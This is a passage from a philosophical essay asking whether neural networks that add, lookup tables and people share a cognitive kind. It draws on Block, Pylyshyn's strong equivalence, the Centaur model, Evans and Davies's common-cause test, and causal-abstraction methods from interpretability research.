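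Arithmetic is a harder case for Block than conversation because people store answers too. Most adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15, and nobody infers that they can't add. Block cited common sense and cognitive psychology to dismiss the suggestion that people might work like his machine. He was surely right about conversations, but less clearly right about single-digit sums. The relevant difference is presumably that the table only stores answers, while adults can also work out 6 + 9 if they forget it and use it in longer sums whose answers they have never stored.

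### How functionalists reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is, and that this role includes its effects on other mental states as well as on behaviour. Block's machine is a problem for functionalism only if inputs and outputs are all that matter. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, call that position input-output functionalism and compare it to the way we classify amplifiers. Anything that turns an input into a correspondingly bigger output is an amplifier, however it does so.

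Functionalists generally respond to such examples by asking whether the imagined system really is unlike us psychologically. If it is, they take the example to show which causal roles matter, not to refute functionalism itself. They accept that Block's machine lacks intelligence, so they reject the version of functionalism that considers only inputs and outputs, and keep the roles of inner states. "Adder" may still be a useful category for an engineer who needs a component, as "amplifier" is, but a psychologist could infer little from it about how its members learn or go wrong.

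McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenges Block's verdict on the machine itself. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle transform it into a giant table that gives the same replies, without any team of people making up conversations. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program, so we can't simply assume that the table lacks intelligence.

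Anyone could do the same for modular addition by running the network on all 12,769 pairs and saving the answers. This table would differ from the earlier one only in how it was made. It would still lose one sum for each erased entry, as any table does. Even if McDermott is right about intelligence, the table's origin does not give it the features we would expect from a shared cognitive kind.

McDermott also notes that a convincing table would have to store delays, since Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If response times are part of the output, a person and a network no longer compute quite the same function. But a table can store a person's times along with the answers, so this stricter definition of the function does not rule out the table.

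Another reply concerns the number of possible conversations. Block mentions an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup>, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Some critics therefore want to define intelligence so that only a system that avoids this explosion of possibilities counts as intelligent. Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence is. He also argued that a condition on how a system avoids the explosion is already a condition on its inner workings.

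The objection from size does not apply to modular addition. Each answer fits into seven bits, so the whole table takes up about 11 kilobytes. Nanda and colleagues' network has 512 × 113 = 57,856 weights between the neurons and the scores alone, more than four for every entry in the table. A rule that favoured the smaller system could therefore easily favour the table.

### Does a shared purpose make the difference?

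To work out that 100 days after a Wednesday is a Friday, a person adds modulo 7, since 100 days is 14 weeks and 2 days. This suits the task because weekdays repeat every seven days. Nanda and colleagues' network adds modulo 113, but nothing in its surroundings repeats every 113 numbers, and its answers are right only in the sense that the training program scores them as right.

The moduli differ here, so the functions differ too. To isolate the "why", we can consider a network that has learned only the 49 sums modulo 7. It computes the same function the person uses for weekdays, but its numbers do not stand for days or anything else. So on the full reading, the network and the person could differ in kind at the top level, whatever their methods.

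The perfect match between the network's function and its training examples cannot explain why one function suits a task better than another, even if the examples count as the network's environment, because every function matches a list of its own answers. In Bechtel and Shagrir's example, by contrast, the relation between velocity and position exists in the eye whatever anyone wants the brain to compute.

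People's reasons can be artificial as well. Beilock's students did modular arithmetic only because psychologists had asked them to. If the immediate task determined the kind, a student would have one capacity in the laboratory and another when planning a holiday, even if the steps were the same. It makes more sense to attach the "why" to the student's general ability to calculate, which developed through counting, measuring and paying for things. The network has no such general ability.

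A network can also acquire a "why" without any change to its weights. If a programmer puts the modulo 7 network into a calendar program and lets 0 stand for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on, the function it computes matches the cycle of the week, although its history has not changed. The table compares five systems that all compute addition modulo 7.

| System | Does its function match the cycle of weekdays? | Did anything shape it for that task? |
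|---|---|---|
| Person working out weekdays | Yes | Yes, learning |
| Network trained on bare sums | No | No |
| The same network in a calendar program | Yes | No |
| Network trained to run a calendar | Yes | Yes, training |
| 49-entry lookup table in a calendar program | Yes | Yes, a programmer's design |

Whether training can give part of a network a purpose is debatable. In biology, a trait has a purpose in the historical sense if it exists because of what earlier versions of it did. Training is somewhat similar. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the waves replaced the memorised answers because they produced the right answers with smaller weights, so in that sense their purpose is to add.

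The purpose, however, seems to belong to the researchers who chose the task. Nothing goes better or worse for the network when it gets a sum right. Khalidi quotes Elisabeth Camp's view that the basic aim of thought is to use information to solve problems and promote one's "survival and flourishing", and a small network has neither at stake. But a pupil who learns long division for an exam also adopts someone else's goal. Training can therefore plausibly supply a purpose in the historical sense, though it supplies less if a purpose requires someone who benefits.

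Khalidi's summary of the book restricts cognition to creatures "who have evolved to flexibly process information". Taken literally, this excludes every AI system, whatever it can do. That is too hasty, because people did not evolve to add modulo 7 either. They have to learn numerals and the seven-day week, which are inventions. If learning provides enough history for human arithmetic, not having evolved cannot by itself disqualify a network. In his reply to Drayson, Khalidi gave a broader description of cognition that does not mention evolution, in which individuals flexibly process information, solve problems and act on their surroundings. A network that does only one operation does not fit this description either, but that is because it lacks flexibility, not because people built it.

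History probably matters more for some capacities than for others. We can apply Ward's test to an exact copy of an adult that came into existence a minute ago. The copy would seem to remember its tenth birthday, but it would not really be remembering it, because it never had one. It could still do arithmetic, using the same methods as the original and making the same sorts of mistakes, and whatever psychologists had learned about the original's arithmetic would apply to the copy. A link to the past may therefore be essential to remembering an event but not to adding. An evolutionary past does not settle every case either. *Episodic Memory in Animals* (2024) treats it as an open problem which differences from human memory make an animal's memory a variant of episodic memory, and which make it a different kind of memory.

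The lookup table in the calendar program is the most awkward case for the full reading. It computes the right function, that function matches the cycle of weekdays, and a programmer made it to work out dates. Khalidi could exclude it for its lack of flexibility, but this would also exclude the network trained to run a calendar, even if that network calculated its answers. Function and purpose together do not distinguish a system that calculates answers from one that looks them up. A criterion that does must consider how the system gets from the question to the answer.

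## Must two systems share an algorithm to share a kind?

A lookup table and a person can give the same answer to every sum and have little else in common. An obvious remedy is to require members of a kind to get their answers in the same way. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set a strict standard for this in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), requiring systems to share both the steps they take and the basic operations that make those steps possible.

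### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same functional architecture.

David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that returns the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged but turns 6 into 126. It might calculate (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) and add n, or it might calculate the same product and add 2n − n. Both methods always give the same answer, but only the second doubles n. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who came up with the example, thought that either description could count as a good explanation of the computer. Buller disagrees, because the descriptions make incompatible claims about what happens between input and output. On his definition, two processes are strongly equivalent only if their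 intermediate states correspond one to one, in the same order.

A system's functional architecture is the set of basic operations and resources from which it builds its algorithms, such as ways of storing and finding symbols. Pylyshyn's example is looking up an entry in a table. A computer that can fetch an item by name needs about the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that keeps all its symbols in a row on a tape, has to move along the tape, and the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. The Turing machine can imitate the other computer and return the same entry, but Pylyshyn would not say it runs the same algorithm directly.

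Dawson (2013) notes in *Mind Body World* that researchers who model thinking on computers do not expect the models to match people physically, since very different materials can provide the same basic operations. The functional architecture consists of these operations, not the hardware that provides them, so strong equivalence does not exclude a machine just because it runs on silicon.

### How to find out which algorithm a person uses

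People's intermediate steps are mostly hidden, but people can sometimes report them. Dawson describes how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked a man to think aloud while he solved the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. Newell and Simon turned the 2,186 words he spoke over twenty minutes into a chart of 238 states of knowledge, such as knowing that R is odd. They then wrote a program of 14 rules that reproduced 75% to 80% of the chart. This overlap is much better evidence that the man and the program shared a method than reaching the same solution would be.

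Errors are also informative. Pylyshyn cites research on children's subtraction which found that apparently random slips followed detailed rules. For instance, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will get 45 for 52 − 17. Someone who knows the child's rule can predict the answer to the next problem.

Psychologists most often use timing to judge whether two systems share an algorithm. Two systems pass Pylyshyn's test, called complexity equivalence, if the work they do varies with the input in the same way. Total time is irrelevant, because one machine may be faster, and a fixed series of steps can count as a single step. But a process that repeats a step more often for some inputs than for others can't be the same algorithm as one that takes a fixed number of steps. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

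The test rules out a lookup table that stores a person's response times along with the answers, because Pylyshyn requires the response time to result from the work a system does. The table does no more work when it looks up a time of 0.9 seconds and waits that long than when it looks up 0.5 seconds.

Response time is only an indirect sign of how much computational work a system does. Pylyshyn mentions a computer that takes longer because its disk drive's arm has further to travel, which reveals nothing about its algorithm. Buller's objection is more basic. Many who favour computational explanations also believe that the same computational step can be a different type of brain event on different occasions. If so, Buller argues, response times give no reason to prefer one algorithm to another, so researchers must study the brain and the algorithm together. Pylyshyn accepts that the method depends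 on some regular link between steps and times, but treats this as an empirical assumption that gains support when different methods agree. The dispute is about how to discover an algorithm, and it matters less for neural networks, where researchers can change the internal activity directly.

Pylyshyn's remaining test separates the architecture from the algorithms that run on it. If an operation changes in a way that makes sense given what someone believes or wants, it is not part of the architecture, because explaining the change requires mentioning beliefs and reasoning. Pylyshyn calls such an operation cognitively penetrable. For example, people who imagine moving an object might move it more slowly if they think it is heavy. The slowness would then reflect what they know about heavy things, not a fixed property of mental imagery. Fear makes the heart beat faster, but this is not cognitive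 penetration, because a faster heartbeat is not a conclusion anyone draws from a belief about danger.

### The tests applied to sums

In his class notes *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Pylyshyn asks why a certain calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large numbers as fast as small ones. The answer has to describe the calculator's method, whereas an electrical or mechanical fault could explain why its printing is faint. The same question about people and networks gives the following results:

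| System | Do larger numbers of the same length take more steps? | Do longer numbers take more steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Child counting on from the larger number | Yes | Yes |
| Person adding in columns on paper | Only if there are more carries | Yes |
| Language model writing out a column addition | Only if there are more carries | Yes |
| Language model answering in one token | No | No, while each number fits in one token |
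| Lookup table that fetches entries by name | No | No |

The test clearly separates the counting child from a network that answers in one pass. It separates adults from the network less clearly, because psychologists disagree about why adults are slower on larger sums. Adults may be counting very fast, which would be a different algorithm from the network's, or they may take longer to recall less practised answers, a delay that may reflect how memory works rather than an extra step.

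The table also shows the limits of timing as evidence. A network that answers at once has the same timing profile as a lookup table, although the two respond differently to damage. Timing can't distinguish the Clock and Pizza networks either, since both take a fixed number of steps for every sum. A language model that writes out its working has much the same timing profile as a person with a pencil, at least in its written steps.

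Errors can distinguish methods that timing can't. A child who forgets to carry gets every sum with a carry wrong, while Qwen3-4B goes wrong mostly when the carry, before it is rounded down, is close to a whole number.

Beliefs affect some parts of how people add but not others. People can count on their fingers when asked, so the choice of method is penetrable. If offered a prize for saying that 6 + 9 is 16, someone can say it, but presumably 15 still comes to mind. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to changing a belief is changing the prompt. If a prompt stipulates that "+" means multiplication, a capable model will answer 20 to 4 + 5, but no prompt changes how the model multiplies activations by weights. If prompts are a fair substitute for beliefs, those multiplications belong to the model's architecture, and the helix it uses for addition belongs to an algorithm built on top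 of them. This test does not apply to the small networks that only do modular addition, because they take no instructions.

### Does predicting people mean working like them?

Marcel Binz and colleagues described a language model called Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychological experiments. Each training text describes an experiment and then lists one person's choices in order, and the model learns to predict those choices. Centaur often predicts people's choices better than models that psychologists designed for a particular task, and Binz and colleagues see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

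Centaur's success is evidence of something close to weak equivalence. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that it is poor evidence of anything stronger. They call the inference from humanlike behaviour to humanlike mechanisms the "ascription fallacy". Centaur was trained to match people's behaviour, so we would expect it to do so whatever its mechanism.

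They tested this with the two-step task, a game in which a first choice usually leads to a particular pair of further options, one of which may win a reward. Other language models, which had no special training on the task but could look up a description of its structure, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Some of the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Models without the special training also matched brain-scan data about as well. A good fit on this task therefore can't show that training on human choices gave Centaur human mechanisms. Centaur may still have them, since all these models learned from human writing and might have picked them up there.

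LAPITHS, Da Pelo and colleagues' framework, also scores how closely a model's mechanisms follow psychological theory. Donvito and Lieto (2026) explain the scoring in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*. A model gets 1 or 0 for each mechanism that a theory requires, weighted by importance. Separate scores cover the range of tasks the model can do and how well its performance matches people's, including its errors and timing. This sensibly makes strong equivalence a matter of degree, but the result depends on which theory supplies the requirements. Donvito and Lieto used two rival theories because psychologists disagree about how people understand metaphors. The same problem would arise with single-digit sums, because people use both counting and recall, and a theory of each would require different mechanisms.

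Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) make a more radical criticism in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that can write a complete description of any task, including the procedure the system uses to do it. For Centaur, that description is always to read some text, predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat. The demon could compare all 12,720 pairs of the 160 experiments without finding a difference. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur does only one task, continuing stories about people in experiments.

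This reasoning proves too much, because it also implies that a language model does a single task when it adds, translates and writes poetry, and that a brain does a single task when it turns signals from the senses into movements. In Pylyshyn's terms, the demon describes something like Centaur's architecture and omits the algorithms that training built on it. Those algorithms can differ between tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of Centaur, addition depends heavily on a small group of neurons, and nobody would expect those neurons to matter as much for every other task.

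Orr and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that Centaur is given a written description of the experiment and does not take part in it. A person choosing between slot machines is trying to win points, while Centaur's task is to predict which machine a person will choose, even if the choice is a bad one. So the two may not even compute the same function for the same reason.

### Telling people and agents apart

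*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents on 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. The tasks included remembering lists of digits, judging whether a rotated shape is a mirror image, and choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. The final data came from 97 people recruited online and 150 agent runs, 50 each for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents used the same web pages as the people, but saw them as a series of screenshots.

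For each task, Rmus and colleagues recorded one overall score and several process measures. In a gambling game, for example, the score measured the outcome, while the process measures included how often a player stayed with a choice after winning or switched after losing. On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' overall scores did not differ significantly from people's. The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to tell people from agents.

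The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 13 matched tasks, the mean AUC was 0.88 with the process measures and 0.55 with the overall score.

The 0.88 is impressive for tasks that take less than a minute each. The contrast with 0.55 is less so, because the researchers picked out those 13 tasks by their similar scores, and because the classifier had several process measures to work with but only one score. Some of the process measures are also just accuracy in finer detail, such as accuracy on shapes with small and large rotations. On the 17 other tasks, the gap was much smaller, at 0.87 against 0.80. (Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably has an interest in tests like these.)

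More importantly, a classifier may detect differences that aren't differences in algorithm, let alone in kind. The same method could probably tell six-year-olds from adults. Some differences may arise because an agent that sees a page as a series of screenshots will click differently from someone watching it continuously.

Rmus and colleagues also tested Centaur on three tasks they could put into words. Its process measures differed from people's by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the three agents. Training on human choices thus seems to bring process measures, as well as outcomes, closer to people's. This is some evidence against the view that Centaur matches only outputs.

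They then trained other models directly on the process measures. A classifier labeled 66% of these models' runs as human, compared with 44% of Centaur's. But when they trained the models on some of the measures and tested them on others from the same task, the figure fell to 39%. If the models had learned the human algorithm, the untrained measures should have improved too. A model can apparently match particular measures of a process without carrying out the process, much as a lookup table can store response times.

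### The case for the algorithm

None of these experiments shows that kinds depend on algorithms. That takes an argument, which might run as follows:

1. Kinds support predictions from one member to another. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* attributes a similar idea to Pylyshyn.
2. For a capacity such as addition, the useful predictions concern which problems take longer, which errors occur, what damage does and what the system can easily learn next.
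3. These depend on the algorithm and the architecture as well as on the function.
4. Systems that share only a function therefore do not share a cognitive kind.

Networks and lookup tables support the third step well, because they fail in different ways when damaged. But the conclusion is only that a shared function is not enough. It does not follow that the algorithms must be identical, since similar ones might support most of the same predictions. Some predictions also hold across different methods. For example, both people and the language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested do worse with larger numbers. If both do worse because they have had less practice with those numbers, the similarity comes from how they learned.

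Matthew Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), makes the stronger claim that a language model's algorithm, in Marr's sense, "determines what kind of system we are actually dealing with". Calling the model a pattern matcher describes what it was trained to do. Kelly compares this to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

Kelly rejects three other accounts for related reasons. The first treats a model as a predictor of sequences, which leaves out the structures inside it. The second catalogues the model's circuits but doesn't explain what sort of system they form. The third treats the model as something like a mind, inferring understanding from behaviour without a mechanism to connect them. Kelly proposes instead that language models are systems of "representational compression". Training preserves the patterns in human writing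 but not the links between particular statements and the evidence for them, so a model can produce a sentence that seems to rest on evidence but isn't connected to any.

The comparison with the river is a good reason to look beyond the training objective, but not to require the same algorithm. "Representational compression" would cover both a model that adds with a helix and one that adds in some other way, so Kelly's own category includes systems with different algorithms. The category also applies to whole systems, and one of a system's capacities can belong to a different kind from the system as a whole.

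### One person, several algorithms

The main objection to requiring a shared algorithm is that even one person uses different algorithms for the same task. A child may work out 3 + 8 by counting on from 8 on Monday and remember the answer on Tuesday. Adults, too, recall some answers and work out others. If each algorithm makes a separate kind, one person's ability to add is several kinds of ability, and the kind in use can change from one sum to the next.

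Requiring a shared algorithm would quickly multiply the number of kinds. Under Pylyshyn's timing test, searching a list from the front and searching it from the back are different processes, although he notes that many theorists would call them the same algorithm. By that standard, adding columns from left to right would differ in kind from adding them from right to left. Under Buller's definition, adding n would also differ in kind from adding 2n − n.

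Splitting a kind by algorithm is sometimes justified. Siegler's work on children's response times showed that "counting on" is a better category than "adding" for predicting how long a sum will take. But a criterion that always splits this way loses everything that connects the methods, such as the way practice turns counting into remembering. Such facts are about a person's arithmetic as a whole, so there would be nothing for them to describe if arithmetic were only a list of unrelated kinds.

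A defender of the criterion can reply that kinds have subkinds. Counting on and recall would be two subkinds of human addition, as episodic and semantic memory may be two subkinds of memory. Psychologists could then generalise about the broader kind or its subkinds, whichever works. But this reply gives up the claim that a shared algorithm is necessary, because the broader kind now contains different algorithms. Its members must have something else in common, and if that is only the function, then the network and the lookup table also belong to the kind.

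Pylyshyn's idea of functional architecture gives a better answer. He describes this architecture as what stays fixed while thoughts and methods change. A person uses the same memory and the same limited attention whether they count, split numbers or recall an answer. This explains why the methods belong to the same kind, why people can switch between them, and why a network with none of these resources is different. It also fits the test of penetrability, since instructions can change a person's method but not the resources available for it.

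This reply keeps one person's arithmetic in a single broad kind, but that kind now depends mostly on the architecture, and the algorithm matters only for the subkinds. The architecture alone can't distinguish arithmetic from chess, because people use the same memory and attention for both. The broad kind would have to be something like "adding, on a human architecture".

Practice raises a further difficulty, because Pylyshyn allows that long repetition can turn a slow series of steps into a new basic operation. If that happens when a child learns to add, the child and the adult she becomes have different architectures, and under the reply they again belong to different kinds. One could answer that she has stored new facts in the same memory, so her architecture has not changed. That is plausible for remembering that 6 + 9 is 15, but less so for a procedure that has become automatic.

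Requiring a human architecture would also have an odd consequence for AI. According to Dawson, many researchers in the classical tradition think the human architecture is a production system, a set of if-then rules acting on a short-term memory. Newell and Simon's 1972 program, which solved one kind of letter puzzle with 14 rules, was a production system. If those researchers are right, this requirement would make that program closer in kind to a person doing arithmetic than any language model that adds in a single pass.

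## Could a level between function and algorithm fix the kind?

If a shared function is enough for a shared kind, the lookup table belongs to the same kind as a person, but if a shared algorithm is necessary, one child's arithmetic splits into several kinds. A natural response is to look for a description with more detail than the function and less than the algorithm. Philosophers proposed two such criteria in the 1980s, decades before anyone had examined how a neural network adds.

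### What information does the system use?

Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, proposed a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational level (level 1) and algorithmic level (level 2). A description at this level specifies the information a system draws on to compute its function, but not the procedure that uses it. Two systems can compute the same function from different information, or use the same information in different algorithms.

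Suppose a Clock network, a Pizza network, a person and a lookup table all add modulo 113. The two networks use the same information, the positions of the numbers on a few circles. They differ only in how they use it, with the Clock network adding angles and the Pizza network averaging points. A person who adds 55 and 71, divides 126 by 113 and keeps the remainder uses decimal digits, single-digit sums and the size of the modulus. The table uses 12,769 separate facts. Level 1.5 therefore seems to group the two networks together and separate them from the person and the table.

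This result depends on what counts as the same information. Because 113 is prime, no two of the numbers from 0 to 112 share a position on any of the network's circles. At frequency 14, for example, 55 is the only number at 293.1°. Anyone who knew the exact angle could work out the number, and vice versa. So if the information in a state is whatever one could infer from it, the network and the person have the same information about 55. They differ in what they make explicit. Marr used that difference to distinguish representations, and he put representation at the algorithmic level, so level 1.5 can separate the network from the person only by using a distinction from the level below.

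The language model GPT-J has a circle with period 10 that carries the same information as the units digit. A person adding in columns also uses that information, but a small network trained on sums modulo 113 does not. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J's method the same name as the small network's method, "the Clock", but at level 1.5 GPT-J may be closer to the person.

### One cause for many answers

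A different proposal came out of a dispute about grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes W. V. Quine's example of a group of Danish boys, half of whom learn English from one grammar and half from another. The grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all speak alike. Both grammars correctly describe all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Quine's challenge was to explain this difference when speakers can't state the rules they follow.

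In 1981, Gareth Evans described a toy language of ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One theory lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives the meaning of each of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the sentences the same meanings, but they lead us to expect different patterns of learning and loss. If a speaker's understanding depends on the 20 words, an injury that destroys the grasp of one name should affect all ten sentences containing it. If the speaker learned 100 separate meanings, an injury could destroy any one of them and leave the rest intact. Evans therefore credited a speaker with tacit knowledge of the word-by-word theory only if, for each word, a single underlying state explained the speaker's understanding of all the sentences containing it.

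Martin Davies developed this into a general test, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies to language models. It has three conditions:

1. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
2. When several input-output pairs follow a common pattern, one internal mechanism must be at work in all of them.
3. The inputs that follow the pattern must share a physical property that engages this mechanism.

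Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 passes the test, but a lookup table that gives the same answers fails the second condition. Of the 12,769 possible sums, 225 include the number 55, and the network uses a single embedding of 55 in all of them. If someone replaced it with the embedding of 20, the network should answer all 225 as if 55 were 20. A table that stores each pair separately has no single part responsible for all 225 answers, and overwriting an entry changes only one.

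However, a table with a better layout would pass too. It could have a row for each first number and a pointer from 55 to its row. Redirecting that pointer to the row for 20 would change 113 answers at once, just as changing an embedding would. A network that has memorised its training sums also has one embedding per number, so a common cause for the sums involving 55 is not enough to distinguish calculating from remembering.

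Davies's test is relative to a pattern, so the remedy is to choose a pattern that has more to do with addition. One such pattern is that 113 different sums, including 55 + 71 and 20 + 106, have the answer 13. The Clock network sends all of these sums to the same direction on each circle before it chooses an answer. The table has 113 unconnected entries that happen to contain the same number, even if it finds each entry by row.

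People pass the test for some patterns and probably fail it for others. When a child forgets to carry, a single gap in knowledge accounts for all the resulting mistakes. But an adult may store 6 + 9 = 15 and 6 + 8 = 14 as separate facts, which would make that part of their arithmetic resemble the table. A person and a Clock network may both have a single state for 55 without sharing any rule about carrying. The test gives a definite answer for each rule, but it doesn't determine which rules two systems must have in common to share a capacity for addition.

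### Objections to the common-cause test

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the test. Such a network represents coffee slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no physical property that all the coffee inputs share. Applied strictly, the test groups these networks with lookup tables, which is an odd result for a test meant to distinguish rules from lists.

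Budding replies that the inputs need only be similar enough to lead to the same processing. The main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to reworded prompts, as expected if one mechanism produces all the answers. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits can also succeed in layers other than those where a fact appears to be stored, so an edit might work by adding a new cause that overrides the old one. In that case, its success would not show that the original answers had a common cause.

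Davies's worry applies less to the small networks, because they receive 55 as the same pattern every time. Even in a language model, a token starts with the same embedding in every context, and only later layers change it.

Wright (1986) objects that Evans's account makes it hard to see how philosophers could carry out even the early stages of a theory of meaning a priori. That is a problem for a priori philosophy of language, but it seems to be an advantage for classifying networks and people, since whether two systems share a causal structure should depend on what is inside them.

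A more relevant limitation of the common-cause test is that passing it shows that a system has a reusable state for a number, but shows little about how widely the system can use that state. Evans held that a belief must be available for many different projects. A person who believes that some soup is poisoned may refuse it, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy, whereas a rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food has only a disposition to avoid it. The small network's state for 55 is more like the rat's disposition, because the network uses it only for adding modulo 113, while a person can use the number 55 to check change, guess someone's age or decide whether to overtake.

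### Letting variation among people set the standard

In *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021), Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins ask when a neural network describes the same mechanism as a brain. They say the comparison must use a description that leaves out a lot of detail but is still complete enough to produce behaviour from inputs. They also require researchers to match the network to the brain by the same principles they use to match one brain to another.

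In the second part, Cao and Yamins try to find the right level of detail rather than simply choosing one. No two monkeys have visual systems that correspond neuron for neuron, so neuroscientists who pool data from several monkeys already ignore some differences. They propose ignoring the same sorts of difference when one of the systems is artificial. If a network differs from a monkey's brain only in ways that monkeys' brains differ from each other, calling its mechanism different would be arbitrary.

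A similar standard, based on variation within one design, works well among the small networks. It would ignore which frequencies a network uses, because those depend on the random starting weights.

This approach works less well for arithmetic in people, because their methods vary so much. A standard broad enough to cover both recall and shortcuts might also admit machines that do neither in a very human way. A standard based only on adults who recall the answer would be narrower, but someone would have to decide that these adults are the right comparison group, which reintroduces the choice the approach was supposed to avoid. Researchers also have far less detailed recordings of people doing sums than of monkeys looking at pictures.

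### Seven features of process

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) propose a criterion for intelligence in general. They argue that Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is too strict a standard for systems made from different materials, and that matching outputs is too lenient. Instead, they compare how systems go about solving problems. They call a match of this kind "strong equivalence" and rename Pylyshyn's relation "hard equivalence". Reusing Pylyshyn's term can confuse readers, so "process match" is a safer name for their idea.

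They list seven features and judge nine kinds of AI system, from the prompting methods of 2022 to recent coding agents and "AI scientists". A system may carry out a given feature, merely display it (its output looks as if the feature were present), or lack it.

| Feature | What it involves | In the nine kinds of AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Making attempts and improving on the failures | All carry it out, reasoning models only on hard tasks |
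| Temporal extension | Coming back to the work and building on earlier attempts | All only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Noticing that a problem is badly posed and not settling too early | All only display it |
| Feedback with the medium | Letting the material change the course of the work | Seven carry it out, two lack it |
| Value-laden framing | Judging which problems and moves are worthwhile | AI scientists display it, the rest lack it |
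| Social and dialogical accountability | Answering other people's objections | Four display it, five lack it |
| Formative dimension | Being changed by practice | Three display it, six lack it |

No system carries out more than two of the seven features. Some of these judgements depend heavily on how Richardson and colleagues define the features. They count an agent as carrying out temporal extension only if the agent itself retains what it learned earlier, so notes that it reads back don't count. Yet their biological examples of temporal extension include trails that animals build up over time, which are also outside the animals. If they replied that the trail is part of the colony, and that the colony is what solves the problem, then an agent and its notes could equally make up one system.

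The criterion is also not really between function and algorithm. Richardson and colleagues say that a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site and a mathematician working on a proof both go through a cycle of trial and revision, though their outputs have nothing in common. They also allow that a system with a worse answer can score higher on process than one with a better answer. Two systems can therefore match on process without matching on function, whereas a match at level 1.5 would include a match on function.

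The seven features barely apply to simple arithmetic. An adult who recalls that 6 + 9 is 15 makes no failed attempts and revises nothing, and the same is true of a trained Clock network and a lookup table. The features therefore can't be used to tell whether two systems add in the same way, though they may be useful for comparing how people and AI agents do research.

### How to test for a match

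Level 1.5, the common-cause test and Cao and Yamins's proposal all need a way to check whether an abstract description applies to a network. Researchers often use causal abstraction, an approach that Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021. A high-level description is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the description always has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

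Take a description in which a network holds the first number, holds the second number and adds them modulo 113. The test runs as follows:

1. Choose two sums, such as 55 + 71 and 20 + 30.
2. In the description, replace the first number of the first sum with that of the second. This gives 20 + 71, so the predicted answer is 91.
3. In the network, record the activity that supposedly represents the first number during 20 + 30, and put it in the same place during 55 + 71.
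4. Check whether the network answers 91, and repeat with many other pairs.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of correct predictions. Baeumel and colleagues ran this type of test on digits, and replacing the activity of the neurons for the units digit turned 578 into 573.

Descriptions with different variables predict different results, so how detailed a description is determines what we can test, though the result depends on the network. In column addition, 36 + 59 involves a carry from the units to the tens, whereas 31 + 52 doesn't. If a network adds in columns, copying the absence of a carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 95 to 85. If nothing in the network can be swapped to produce this effect, the network has no separate carry.

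### Too many descriptions pass

Two studies from 2025 found that passing such tests shows less than it seems to. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions so they could list and check every candidate explanation. Different parts of the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the network's internal causal structure, and a single algorithm could match the network in several places.

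Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a broader result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The test requires a translation between the network's activity and the variables in the description. If that translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also demonstrated this with untrained language models, whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The models could not do this, but with a flexible enough translation they scored 100% accuracy on the test for an algorithm that can.

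Hilary Putnam similarly argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine, if we can group its physical states however we like. In both cases, the translation supplies the computation that the object or network was supposed to perform.

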